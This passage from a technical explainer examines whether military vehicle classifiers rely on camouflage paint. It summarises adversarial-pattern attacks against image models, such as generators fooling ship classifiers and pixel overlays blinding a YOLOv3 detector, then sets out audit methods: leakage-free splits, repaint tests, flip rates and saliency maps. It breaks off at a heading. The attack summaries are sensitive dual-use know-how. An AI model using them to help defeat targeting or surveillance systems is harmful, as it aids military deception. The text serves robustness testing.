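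Retraining can also create a new spurious feature. Newdick suggests that developers could teach a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But the striped vehicles reported so far are all trucks. A classifier trained on these images could learn that stripes mean "truck", just as Bacha and George's network learned that a coloured square meant "dog". It would then mistake striped tanks for trucks. Marijan warned of a worse error, in which a system trained too aggressively on one pattern flags a similar-looking logo on a civilian vehicle.

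### Nets, cages and tyres

Vehicle crews in Ukraine have also added nets, metal cages, spikes and, earlier in the war, logs. Many of these additions are meant to stop or weaken an incoming weapon, but they also change the vehicle's outline. The "turtle tank", which carries a large shell of improvised armour, is an extreme case. A classifier that relies on shape can recognise a repainted vehicle but fail on one with these additions, because the visible shape no longer matches its training images.

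The worked example shows how covering and repainting can interact. A net that hides both paint and shape removes all the evidence, so the ideal classifier's accuracy and confidence both fall to 50%. A covering that disguises the outline but leaves some paint visible removes only the shape evidence. If the paint still follows the old rule, accuracy remains 95%. If the enemy has also swapped its colours, accuracy falls to 5% while mean confidence is 95%, higher than the 86% mean confidence for a swap without the covering. A real network's results might differ from these figures, since a net would be unfamiliar if the training images contained none.

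The best-known added structures are the tyres on Russian bombers. A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS at Engels-2 Air Base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. The publication *The War Zone* suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare sensor images with stored images of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

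Newdick treats Moore's remark as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. The remark is more direct evidence about computer vision models than about Russian intentions, and it came without figures or model names. It also doesn't show that tyres caused a weapon to miss a bomber. The case is still useful because it differs from that of the striped trucks. Tyres break up the shape of a plane seen from above, so a model could fail to recognise a plane covered in them even if it had never relied on paint.

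Zhang and colleagues measured how corner reflectors affect vehicle detection in simulated radar images. These cheap metal devices return a strong radar echo and appear as bright spots. The detector, trained on MSTAR vehicles set into larger radar scenes, reached a mAP of 57. Adding a simulated reflector about 30 cm wide to the centre of each vehicle lowered the score to 32, while reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. After retraining with reflectors on the vehicles, the detector scored 56, so the advantage would last only until the detector's operators updated it. Zhang and colleagues add that a cluster of bright spots could attract attention.

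### Patterns computed against a model

To make an adversarial pattern, an attacker reverses training by holding the model fixed and adjusting the image to increase the model's errors. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. Without that access, in a black-box attack, the attacker can build a substitute model, compute a pattern against it, and rely on the two models sharing weaknesses.

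Zhang and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, the collection of small everyday photographs that Bacha and George also used, and it classified 73% of unaltered test images correctly. They then attacked it with different amounts of information:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its training images and its design | 10% |
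| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training images only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Since guessing would give 10%, even the least informed attacker removed most of the network's ability to classify images. Blurring the substitute model's data to imitate a different camera weakened the black-box attack only slightly, leaving accuracy at 20%. Secrecy alone therefore gave little protection in this test. But the attacker could alter every pixel of a small image, which nobody can do with paint. Zhang and colleagues also warn that results will vary between systems.

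In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment restricted the changes to areas that a navy could paint. They trained classifiers to tell military from civilian ships, or frigates from cruise ships, in greyscale photographs. The larger training set held 93,000 images. They then trained a second network, a generator, to fill a marked area on each frigate with a pattern that would make a classifier call the ship civilian. To imitate paint, they made the pattern slightly transparent and blurred its edges.

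A generator trained against one classifier easily fooled that classifier. Other classifiers are harder to fool, so the researchers also trained a generator against four networks at once, aiming to bring the networks' confidence that a frigate was military below 25%. The results indicate that this can weaken a wider range of classifiers. However, the patterns existed only in edited photographs, and the tests shown used six frigate images, so the study provides little evidence of how well the patterns would work on a painted ship at sea.

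The Norwegian study also offers a rough comparison for the Russian trucks, because both generators trained against a single classifier produced stripes. Before testing these patterns, Løkken and colleagues filled the same areas with an ordinary checkerboard. Every classifier still confidently recognised the frigates as military, so bold contrast alone was not enough to fool them. Ships differ from trucks, and the checkerboard covered only part of each hull, but the result is a reason not to assume that any vivid pattern will fool a classifier. There is also no published evidence that anyone computed the Russian patterns against a model.

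Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested an attack that changes the camera feed instead of the vehicle. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, they computed an overlay for the whole image to make a detector miss every vehicle. The overlay changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the brightness range, which was hard for an untrained viewer to notice. The detector was YOLOv3, an older public design that they had trained on videos of nine military and civilian vehicles.

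Using thermal images taken by day, they computed one overlay from vehicles at 1,500 m and tried it at seven other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 m. The detector's average mAP fell from 55 to 7, with a median loss of about 90% across the distances. They computed another overlay from only two vehicles, a BMP-2 and a civilian SUV, and tried it on the seven other vehicles. Average mAP fell from 62 to 2, with a median loss of 97%. In visible light, where they trained a separate detector and overlay, the average loss was smaller, at 75%. The T-72's score fell from 93 to 20.

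The overlays that van Lier and colleagues computed worked much less well outside the conditions they were made for. The overlay from daytime thermal images lowered scores by an average of 39% on night-time thermal images and 29% in visible light. The overlay from visible light lowered thermal scores by only 7% by day and 2% at night. In the RAND test, by contrast, an attacker without the original model or data still did great damage. The substitute model in that test had learned from the same sort of pictures as the target, whereas a thermal camera and an ordinary one produce very different images of the same tank.

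An enemy cannot achieve this effect with paint. It would need full knowledge of the detector to compute the overlay, and access to the camera or its video stream to apply it. Van Lier and colleagues describe this as a worst case and consider such an attack generally unlikely to succeed against a well-protected military system. Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder with that much access could also do more destructive things. The TNO result is therefore evidence of how fragile a compromised detector can be, but it does not show what new camouflage could do.

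### Adversarial patterns outdoors

A pattern on a real vehicle has to work despite changes in distance, viewing angle, light and camera quality. In their earlier studies, Løkken and colleagues found that their patterns worked better with added noise or clutter than with reduced contrast or resolution, both of which decrease with distance.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a drone and a Jeep. They computed patterns against three detectors, with full knowledge of each. Their methods were meant to keep the patterns printable, and one was also meant to keep them effective at different sizes. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. They then printed the patterns, attached them to the Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m). At 100 feet, the patterns could make a detector draw its boxes wrongly,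 for instance by marking the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them.

An enemy could use a larger pattern, but that is less practical. Zhang and colleagues estimate that defeating distant surveillance would require patterns at least the size of football fields, which could protect only targets that rarely move. They consider it infeasible to build an effective pattern into a moving vehicle's camouflage paint. A defender can make the attack harder by analysing each image at several sizes, since a pattern that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. RAND's other defences had greater drawbacks. For example, scrambling the pixels before classification weakened the attacks but also reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

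RAND concludes that adversarial patterns for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because cheaper and more practical methods often exist. The Jeep test supports this for distant surveillance, but the conclusion may not extend to vehicle recognition more generally. Zhang and colleagues studied only how to hide a vehicle, and they judged the detectors on whether they located the Jeep, not on how they labelled it. One of the detectors often labelled it a building even without a pattern. Their results therefore don't show how hard it would be to make a classifier mistake one type of vehicle for another.

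Their scenario also placed the sensor as far as 250 km from the target, whereas an attack drone flies right up to it. But a pattern that works only within 100 feet would have about a second to affect a drone flying at 100 km/h, and by then the drone may already have settled on its target. The pattern's range depends on how many pixels it occupies, so a larger pattern or a sharper camera would let it work from farther away.

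Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a very good pattern would fail against video. At 30 frames per second, if the pattern fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, and a tracking program could follow the vehicle from those detections. But because neighbouring frames are so alike, the detections may come in bursts with long gaps between them rather than at regular intervals.

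Vivid patterns are also of limited practical use because they make a vehicle easier for people to spot. Løkken and colleagues cite earlier work with promising results for physical changes that look natural to people but still confuse a network. With such a pattern, an enemy would not have to choose between hiding from people and hiding from software, but the pattern would still have to work at a distance and in low-resolution images.

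### Why success does not show reliance on camouflage

If a computed pattern makes a classifier label a tank as a truck, this does not prove that the classifier had been using camouflage to recognise tanks. The attacker has searched an enormous number of possible changes for one that raises the score for the wrong class, and the resulting pattern need not resemble any paint scheme in the training data.

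A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Let its score be the sum of wᵢxᵢ over n pixels, where xᵢ is the brightness of a pixel and wᵢ is its weight, and let every weight have the same size, w, but a positive or negative sign. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can choose the direction of every change so that all of them push the score the same way. A random pattern of equal strength pushes some pixels one way and some the other, and most of the effect cancels out:

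- Computed pattern: shift = n × ε × w
- Random pattern: typical shift = √n × ε × w

The computed pattern's effect is therefore √n times as large. For an image of 800 by 800 pixels, the size van Lier and colleagues used, the factor is 800. Even if the weights are so small that no ordinary change of paint would matter, a computed pattern can still have an effect by combining them all. Modern networks are not linear, but the TNO controls fit this account. A random pattern of the same strength lowered the detector's mAP by about 1%, a shuffled copy of the computed pattern (the same pixel values in a different order) lowered it by 16%, and the original lowered it by 89%.

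In the worked example, an adversarial pattern can also defeat a classifier that ignores paint scheme entirely. Suppose the classifier uses only the shape reading, which is right 80% of the time and contributes log-odds of 1.39. Swapping green and tan changes none of its answers. But suppose an attacker finds a pattern that creates false edges and adds 2 to the log-odds of the wrong type. When the shape reading is right, the total is 2 − 1.39 = 0.61 in favour of the wrong type, or 65% confidence. When the reading is wrong, the total is 3.39, or 97%. The classifier's accuracy falls to 0%, with a mean confidence of 71%.

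Besides the checkerboard, Løkken and colleagues pasted parts of cruise-ship photographs into the marked areas of the frigates. The classifiers remained confident that the ships were military, although the computed patterns could fool them. If they had depended heavily on how a civilian ship's surface looks in those areas, the cruise-ship parts should have pushed them towards "civilian". The success of the computed patterns is therefore poor evidence that the classifiers rely on a frigate's paint, though the test doesn't rule this out, since much of the hull remained visible around the pasted area.

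A classifier may still rely on camouflage even if an adversarial pattern fails to fool it. RAND's patterns stopped working once the camera could no longer resolve their details, but a vehicle's overall colour remains visible from much farther away. At that distance, a classifier could resist every adversarial pattern and still mistake a tan tank for a truck because of its colour.

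## Checking the training data and testing on repainted vehicles

Developers need to use ordinary paint to test whether a classifier relies on camouflage, because adversarial patterns are a poor test of that reliance. They first count which patterns appear on which vehicle types, split the data by source, and measure accuracy for each combination of type and pattern, all of which they can do with existing images. They then compare the classifier's predictions before and after repainting a vehicle, which is the only step that isolates the effect of paint.

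### Counting types against patterns

The audit begins with a table that counts the images of each vehicle type in each camouflage pattern. Similar tables for place, date and source show what else a classifier could use to identify a type. Someone has to label the patterns by eye, but one label per vehicle per video is usually enough.

In the worked example of tanks and trucks, a training set of 1,000 images would contain 475 green tanks, 25 tan tanks, 25 green trucks and 475 tan trucks. The odds ratio measures the strength of the link between paint and type:

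(475 × 475) / (25 × 25) = 361

A value of 1 would mean no link between camouflage and vehicle type. Having no images of a combination is worse than having only a few. If the data contain no tan tanks, the classifier never trains on one, and the developers have no test image that could show it misclassifying one.

Large tables also produce false alarms. With 18 vehicle types and 10 patterns there are 180 cells, and about nine would pass a 5% significance test by chance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) deals with the same problem in text classifiers. It tests each pairing of feature and label with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a table at least as lopsided. It corrects for the number of tests and keeps only the links that reappear in a separate part of the data.

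Such tests assume that the images are independent, but frames from the same video are not. Suppose three videos show green tanks and three show tan trucks. If the colors were assigned at random, with three videos of each color, they would still separate the tanks from the trucks one time in ten. A test that treated 100 frames from each video as 600 independent images would put that probability near zero. Each cell should therefore give the number of separate sources as well as images.

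*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that in MSTAR, all the radar images of a vehicle type often have the same background. Counting the images of each type by location would have exposed this weakness.

A classifier may not use a camouflage pattern even if the pattern is linked to a vehicle label in the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs and then edited out ten features linked to the labels. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of these features and RoBERTa on six. The audit identifies which patterns to test, but developers still have to test each classifier separately.

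### Splitting the data by source

If developers choose test images at random from a set of videos, nearly identical frames end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can score well by memorizing training images. This is called data leakage. An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) recalled making this mistake by pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them 70/30 at random.

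The effect can be large. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) used VisDrone, a set of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. With a random split, a small detector reached an mAP of 38.0 on the held-back images but 29.1 on a separate test set. When they kept similar images on the same side of the split, the figures were 30.6 and 29.2. The new split hardly changed the detector's performance on the test set, but it made the held-back score a much more accurate estimate of that performance.

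Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found a similar gap in thermal drone images of people. They inferred from the frame numbers that the images came from 39 recording blocks, each with frames in both the published training and test sets. When they held out whole blocks for testing, the share of people their detector found fell from 32.7% to 12.3%. They call this comparison exploratory, partly because they had chosen some of the detector's settings using frames from the held-out blocks. They also found that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of a mountain search dataset were exact copies of training images. A program can find exact copies in minutes by comparing files.

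Holding out the later part of each video for testing is not enough to prevent inflated scores. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits for a different task, separating the surface colours in an image from its lighting. Quality was 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 when the test frames came from a later part of the same scenes, and 16.16 when whole scenes were new. Splitting by time therefore removed only about a quarter of the random split's inflation. A tank's paint also stays the same throughout a video, so splitting vehicle footage by time would leave the same paint in both the training and test frames.

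Which data to hold out depends on what the test is for. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) used infrared videos of eight vehicle types driving in rough circles. They note that much earlier work on these videos sampled training and test frames uniformly, which can make results unrealistically high. Because they wanted to improve recognition from unfamiliar angles, they instead trained on some orientations and tested on others at right angles to them. But a vehicle's surface looks the same throughout a drive, so a split by orientation would not reveal reliance on paint. To test for reliance on camouflage, it is usually best to hold out a whole operation or exercise, because vehicles that take part in it together often share a paint scheme.

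If nobody recorded where the images came from, developers can infer groups from the images themselves. Patil and colleagues ran each image through a pretrained network, linked images whose internal representations were very similar, and kept every linked group on one side of the split. On photographs of wheat fields, the groups closely matched the regions where the photographs were taken. CLIP tends to group Ukrainian vehicle images by video, which is a warning sign in a classifier but would be useful for this purpose.

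Whatever unit the developers use to split the data, they should choose the test set once and keep it unchanged. Another engineer in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* blamed leakage on constant re-splitting, which left no valid test data.

Splitting the data by source does not remove a link between camouflage and vehicle type that appears in every source. If 95% of the tanks are green in every operation, the classifier in the worked example will score 95% even on an operation left out of its training data. Developers also need to calculate the score separately for each camouflage pattern.

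### Accuracy for each combination

The classifier in the worked example always follows paint, so its results on 1,000 test images with the same mix as the training data are:

| | Green | Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 475 of 475 correct | 0 of 25 correct |
| Trucks | 0 of 25 correct | 475 of 475 correct |

Overall accuracy is 95%, but it falls to 50% when each cell gets equal weight, and it is 0% on the conflict group, the tan tanks and green trucks. Ravuru and Srivastava use the same comparison as a first screen. They take examples that have a feature but not its usual label, and check whether the model gives that label more often than it does when the feature is absent. Here the classifier calls every green truck a tank and no tan truck a tank.

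Conflict groups are often too small to give a reliable estimate of accuracy. A test set of 100 images with this mix would contain only five. If the classifier got all five wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on its accuracy for such images would still be 45%. If it got 50 out of 50 wrong, the limit would be 6%. Searching specifically for conflict images is therefore worthwhile, even though a test set with many of them no longer reflects how common they are.

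Low accuracy in a cell can have causes other than paint. If the only pictures of tan tanks show them in a dust storm, the dust may be the cause. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a detector trained on ordinary photographs scored an mAP of 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles, 75.4 on vehicles with multi-spectral camouflage, 60.4 on vehicles under nets and 54.1 on vehicles covered in foliage. Multi-spectral camouflage is the closest of the three to a repaint because it mostly changes the surface and leaves the outline intact, and the 11-point drop may partly reflect the changed surface. But the scores for uncamouflaged and multi-spectral vehicles come from different photographs and do not cover the same vehicle types. Separating the effect of paint from these other differences requires two images of the same vehicle in the same scene with different paint.

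### The repaint test

In a repaint test, developers show the classifier pairs of images that differ only in the vehicle's camouflage pattern:

flip rate = pairs on which the answer changes / all pairs

In the worked example, swapping green and tan flips every answer the classifier gives, so its flip rate is 100%. A classifier that used only shape would have a flip rate of 0%. For a detector, developers should count the vehicles it no longer finds after the repaint separately from those it labels as a different type.

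Flip rate can reveal a problem that accuracy does not show. Suppose the test set has equal numbers of green tanks, tan tanks, green trucks and tan trucks. The classifier is right on half of the vehicles before the exchange and on the other half afterwards, so its accuracy is 50% both times even though every answer has changed.

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses the same kind of measure on photographs of faces, under the name "rate of flipped predictions". The researchers picked 160 photographs, marked by hand the areas where hair should be added or removed, and used an image-editing model to fill in those areas.

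Paint can influence a classifier even when the flip rate is zero. On the clear side views in the worked example, where the shape reading is right 99% of the time, exchanging the colours flips no answers. But the classifier's confidence falls from 99.9%, when paint and the shape reading agree, to 84% after the repaint. On a blurred image, the same influence could decide the answer. Recording the change in each score as well as the flips, as Ravuru and Srivastava do with their edited sentences, helps reveal this influence.

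#### The spurious score

Flip rate counts every change of predicted class, whereas the spurious score measures whether a suspected feature pushes images towards one particular class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) defined the score in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a study of explanation methods. It is the share of images that move to the class when the feature is added, among those that lack the feature and that the model does not already assign to the class.

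In the worked example, the classifier calls every tan vehicle a truck. When the same vehicles are painted green, it calls them all tanks, so green has a spurious score of 100% for "tank".

The two measures differ more when the paint is new. Suppose the classifier treats stripes as green, and the developers paint stripes on equal numbers of green and tan vehicles. The classifier still labels the green vehicles "tank", and it changes the label of the tan ones from "truck" to "tank". The flip rate is 50%, but the spurious score of stripes is 100% for "tank" and 0% for "truck".

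The types predicted after repainting also help explain the flips. If the classifier mostly assigns repainted vehicles to the type that had the new pattern in training, it has probably learned to associate that pattern with that type. If its predictions scatter over many types, the new paint may have hidden the vehicle's outline or made the image unlike anything in the training data. Swapping two patterns from the training data makes such unfamiliar images less likely, so it is a better first test than inventing a new pattern.

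Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score exceeded 0.85 and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and class they tested. They chose these limits to separate models they had deliberately trained to rely on a cue from models they had not. The limits are not safety standards, and a classifier with a score of 0.4 would fit neither group but could still make many errors after a repaint.

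### Making repainted pairs

Developers can photograph real vehicles or scale models before and after painting, render a 3D model in two patterns, or edit existing photographs.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vehicles | High: vehicles, paint, crews and a site | Highest | Light, weather and camera position change between photographs |
| Scale models | Low | Real paint and light, but simplified surfaces and scenery | Plastic and miniature scenes look different from vehicles in the field |
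| Rendered 3D models | Much work at first, little per extra image | Depends on the model and the rendering | The classifier may treat all rendered images as unfamiliar |
| Edited photographs | Low per image, plus checking | Real scenes, but artificial paint | The edit may change shape, shading or background |

Di, Cai and colleagues note in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* that physical tests of adversarial camouflage have mostly used scale models, so its effect on full-size objects is largely unverified. Scale models do make it easy to keep the camera and lamps still while changing the paint. A photograph of a 1/35 replica from 2 metres corresponds to a view of the real vehicle from 70 metres, so testing longer ranges requires more space or a lower image resolution.

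Rendering gives the tightest control because a program can keep the shape, camera and light exactly the same. *TACO* (2024) used a 3D model of an M923 military truck with 24,784 faces, the small flat surfaces that make up its shape. *TACO* separated the body and tarpaulin, which crews usually paint, from parts such as wheels and bumpers. The paintable parts made up 5% of the faces but about 80% of the visible surface. The striped Russian trucks also had painted wheels and tyres, so a test of that scheme would need to repaint those parts too. Preparing the models takes effort even when they are free. Mital and colleagues set the materials of free 3D vehicle models by hand to imitate infrared images. If a classifier already does badly on rendered vehicles in familiar paint, its flip rate on them is weak evidence of how it would handle real ones.

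Editing photographs is the quickest method, but the edit can change more than the paint. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, researchers asked an image-editing model to add a net to a vehicle. The gun barrel grew in one result and disappeared in another. Either change could alter the answer of a classifier that doesn't rely on camouflage. The researchers discarded images with added vehicles, distorted outlines, unfinished parts, merged objects or camouflage in physically impossible places. The same rules would suit repainted pairs. They also lacked real photographs of the same vehicle before and after camouflage, so for one set of pairs they used the editing model to remove camouflage from real photographs and chose the most plausible result by hand. Developers could make repainted pairs in both directions, so that the new pattern is not always in the edited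 image.

Shading is harder to check. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used the lightness of the original image to preserve shading when it recoloured vehicles. But lightness also carries surface texture, and the repainted vehicles did not keep their shading perfectly. The method worked less well on views from the ground because it copied colours from the vehicle's surroundings, which in those views often included distant or unrelated objects.

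Someone who knows the vehicles should try to name the type in each repainted image without seeing the original. If they cannot, the repainting has hidden the vehicle's shape, and a change in the classifier's prediction is not good evidence that it relies on paint.

#### The control edit

Even a good edit may leave traces that affect a classifier. A control edit uses the same tool to alter something irrelevant to vehicle type, such as the colour of the sky, and changes about as many pixels by about as much. The share of answers that change shows how sensitive the classifier is to editing in general. The altered feature must also be unrelated to vehicle type in the training data, which the audit can show. The ground, for example, would be a poor choice if the classifier has learned to identify vehicles by their surroundings. A second useful control repaints a vehicle in its own pattern, which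 should not change the classifier's answer.

In the radar experiments that removed the vehicle from each image, Shaya used a control of this kind. The position of the blanked-out square might have revealed the vehicle type, so Shaya trained a network on the square's outline alone. Its accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 2.5% for guessing and 63.3% for a network also given the background. The outline provided a little information, but far too little to explain the main result.

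### How certain a flip rate is

A flip rate from a sample of pairs is an estimate. If p is the measured rate and n the number of independent pairs, the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the classifier's answer flips in 30% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 6.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 24% and 36%. If answers flipped in 5% of 200 control edits, the difference would be 25 points, with a margin of about 7 points if the two sets of images were independent. Editing alone would then be unlikely to explain the difference.

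The pairs are often not independent. Suppose the 200 pairs show 20 vehicles, ten times each. If the classifier gave the same result for all ten pairs of a vehicle, the sample would be equivalent to 20 independent pairs, and the margin would be 20 points. If the results for pairs of the same vehicle had a correlation of 0.5, the sample would be equivalent to about 36 independent pairs, with a margin of 15 points.

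*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection with laser scanners, avoids this error by averaging the frames of each recorded sequence into one value and counting sequences instead of frames. This gave one of its test sets a sample size of 21. Venkat and Anjali use a bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw whole locations at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result each time to see how much it varies. This matters when one source dominates, as in their mountain search data, where one of the 15 locations contained 1,312 of the 3,091 people and accounted for about half of an improvement they measured. For a repaint test, developers could draw vehicles or operations in the same way.

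### Two experiments on military vehicles

A small US Army experiment came close to a repaint test with physical objects. Yu and Chopra describe it in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center. They trained convolutional networks to recognise the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier, using 1/35 scale plastic models to represent them. They then altered the appearance of the plastic models and photographed them with a smartphone. They call the work an initial study of how physical changes degrade a network's performance. The abstract does not quantify the loss or specify whether only the paint changed, so it does not establish that the experiment isolated the effect of paint.

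The 2025 CLIP study by van Woerden and colleagues is larger and gives detailed results, but it tests the effect of covering parts of the image instead. The researchers had about 30 test photographs of each vehicle type and used five kinds of grey mask, including small dots that imitate snow. They averaged each model's accuracy over all levels of coverage and divided that average by the model's accuracy without a mask. A result of 100% would mean that the masks made no difference to average accuracy.

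| Model | Accuracy without mask | Share kept under bars | Share kept under snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older CLIP, convolutional | 34.8% | 50.0% | 38.2% |
| Older CLIP, transformer | 34.8% | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Newer CLIP, no vehicle training | 55.6% | 71.9% | 54.0% |
| Same, final layer trained on vehicles | 84.0% | 68.8% | 36.0% |
| Same, all layers trained on vehicles | 93.3% | 74.3% | 44.5% |
| Largest CLIP, no vehicle training | 88.5% | 83.7% | 71.4% |

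The 84.0% comes from the results table, while the abstract gives 88.0% for the same model. Training only the final layer raised ordinary accuracy but made the model more fragile, which comparing the models on ordinary accuracy alone would not have shown. With snow over 30% of the image, it scored 43.1%, compared with 49.1% for the model with no vehicle training.

The researchers assigned photographs to training and test sets at random. Single photographs from public sources carry less risk of leakage than video frames, but two pictures from the same exercise could still have been split between the two sets. This could have inflated the scores of the two models trained on vehicles, but not those of the others.

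The masks in the CLIP study only hide parts of the image, so the study does not isolate the effect of paint, and a good result is not evidence that a classifier ignores paint. A classifier that relied entirely on colour might do well when vertical bars cover the image, since the gaps between them would still show whether the vehicle was green or tan.

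## Using explanations to find out what the classifier relies on

Covering parts of an image can also help explain a single prediction. If a classifier stops labeling a vehicle a T-72 when a mask hides the turret, something in the turret area contributed to that prediction. Many explanation methods build on this idea. They work on images that developers already have, so they take less preparation than a repaint test, and they can point to cues that nobody thought to test. But camouflage paint is on the vehicle itself, so an explanation that marks the vehicle as important looks the same whether the classifier relies on its pattern or its shape.

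### Saliency maps made by masking

A saliency map marks which parts of an image raised or lowered the score of a class, usually as a coloured overlay. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe one of the simplest ways to make one in *RISE*:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switch each cell on or off at random.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, blur the borders between cells, and shift it by a random amount.
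3. Darken the image where the cells are off, run the classifier, and record its score for the chosen class.
4. Repeat this with thousands of masks (4,000 or 8,000 in their experiments, depending on the network).
5. Give each pixel the average score over all masks, weighted by how visible each mask left that pixel.

The blurring matters because hard edges and isolated dark pixels can change a classifier's score by themselves. RISE is slow, but it needs only the classifier's inputs and scores. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes this as the method's main advantage. An army can therefore make RISE maps for a classifier it has bought without access to the code.

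The worked example of green tanks and tan trucks shows what such a map would contain. Suppose the image shows a green tank and the classifier reads its shape correctly. Each mask either hides the whole vehicle or leaves it fully visible, with equal probability, and the score for "tank" is 50% when the vehicle is hidden. A pixel on the vehicle gets the average score over the masks that leave the vehicle visible. A pixel on the ground gets the average over both kinds of mask.

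| What the classifier uses | Map value on the vehicle | Map value on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and shape | 98.7% | 74.4% |
| Paint only | 95% | 72.5% |
| Shape only | 80% | 65% |

If the software rescales each map so that its lowest value is blue and its highest is red, all three maps become identical, with a red vehicle on blue ground.

An example from Petsiuk and colleagues has the same ambiguity. A ResNet-50 identified a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, which would make the animal comparable to a vehicle in unfamiliar paint. Colour is a reasonable guess for the cause of the error, but the map marks only the animal, not which of its features mattered. Confirming that colour was the cause would require testing the classifier on a picture of the same sheep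 in white.

SHAP and an earlier method, LIME, usually divide an image into patches of neighbouring pixels and mask different sets of patches. They then fit a simple model in which each patch adds a fixed amount to the score. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) show that only one way of dividing the score among the features, here the patches, meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must receive nothing, and a feature must not lose credit if the model changes so that the feature matters more. Each feature's share is then its Shapley value, the measure that Li and colleagues used on radar images. This is the average change in the output when the feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. An image has too many orders to try, so SHAP estimates the value from a sample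 of masks.

### Saliency maps made from gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) avoid repeated masking in *Grad-CAM*. Their method uses the feature maps in a convolutional network's last filtering layer. These are small grids of numbers, each showing how strongly the network responds to some kind of content at each position. Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score would rise if each number rose slightly, which is the gradient. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

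saliency at a position = max(0, Σₖ weightₖ × feature mapₖ at that position)

This takes one run of the network and part of a backward calculation, so it is typically at least about ten times as efficient as masking. But it requires access to the network's internals, and the map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. They note that a map at that resolution can locate a cat without making clear why the network predicted "tiger cat".

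Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse, so "Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" combines it with a finer gradient map. The combined map marked a cat's stripes, eyes and pointed ears. On a vehicle, it might trace the edges of camouflage blotches, which would be a better reason to suspect that the classifier relies on paint than a heatmap that is red across the whole hull. But blotch edges can coincide with the edges of panels and hatches, and marking a feature does not show whether the classifier's answer would change without it.

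Setting negative values to zero can also hide a conflict between cues. Suppose a classifier calls a green truck a tank. The map for "tank" shows only areas whose net effect favours "tank", so an analyst should also make a map for "truck". If both maps mark the same part of the vehicle, that part may contain evidence for both types, as it would if its paint favoured "tank" and its shape favoured "truck". This overlap is only a hint, because it can also occur when the two types of vehicle share similar parts.

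A map can look plausible even when the prediction is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues adversarially altered a picture of a dog and a cat so that a network was more than 99.99% confident it showed an airliner. The maps for the dog and cat classes still marked the correct animals.

Researchers used Grad-CAM to find a spurious feature in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The network had learned from 250 search-engine images of each and was 82% accurate at test time. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, a retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps helped because a face occupies a different part of the picture from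 a uniform or a stethoscope, but the researchers still had to count the men and women in the training images to connect the highlighted faces to gender.

*Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition* (Schwegmann, 2022) describes how camouflage designers can also use LIME and Grad-CAM to look for ways to make a classifier perform worse. Schwegmann adds that the features a classifier uses depend mostly on its training data. An enemy who uses these tools on a substitute model may therefore find different weaknesses from those of the real classifier.

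### Why a map cannot separate paint from shape

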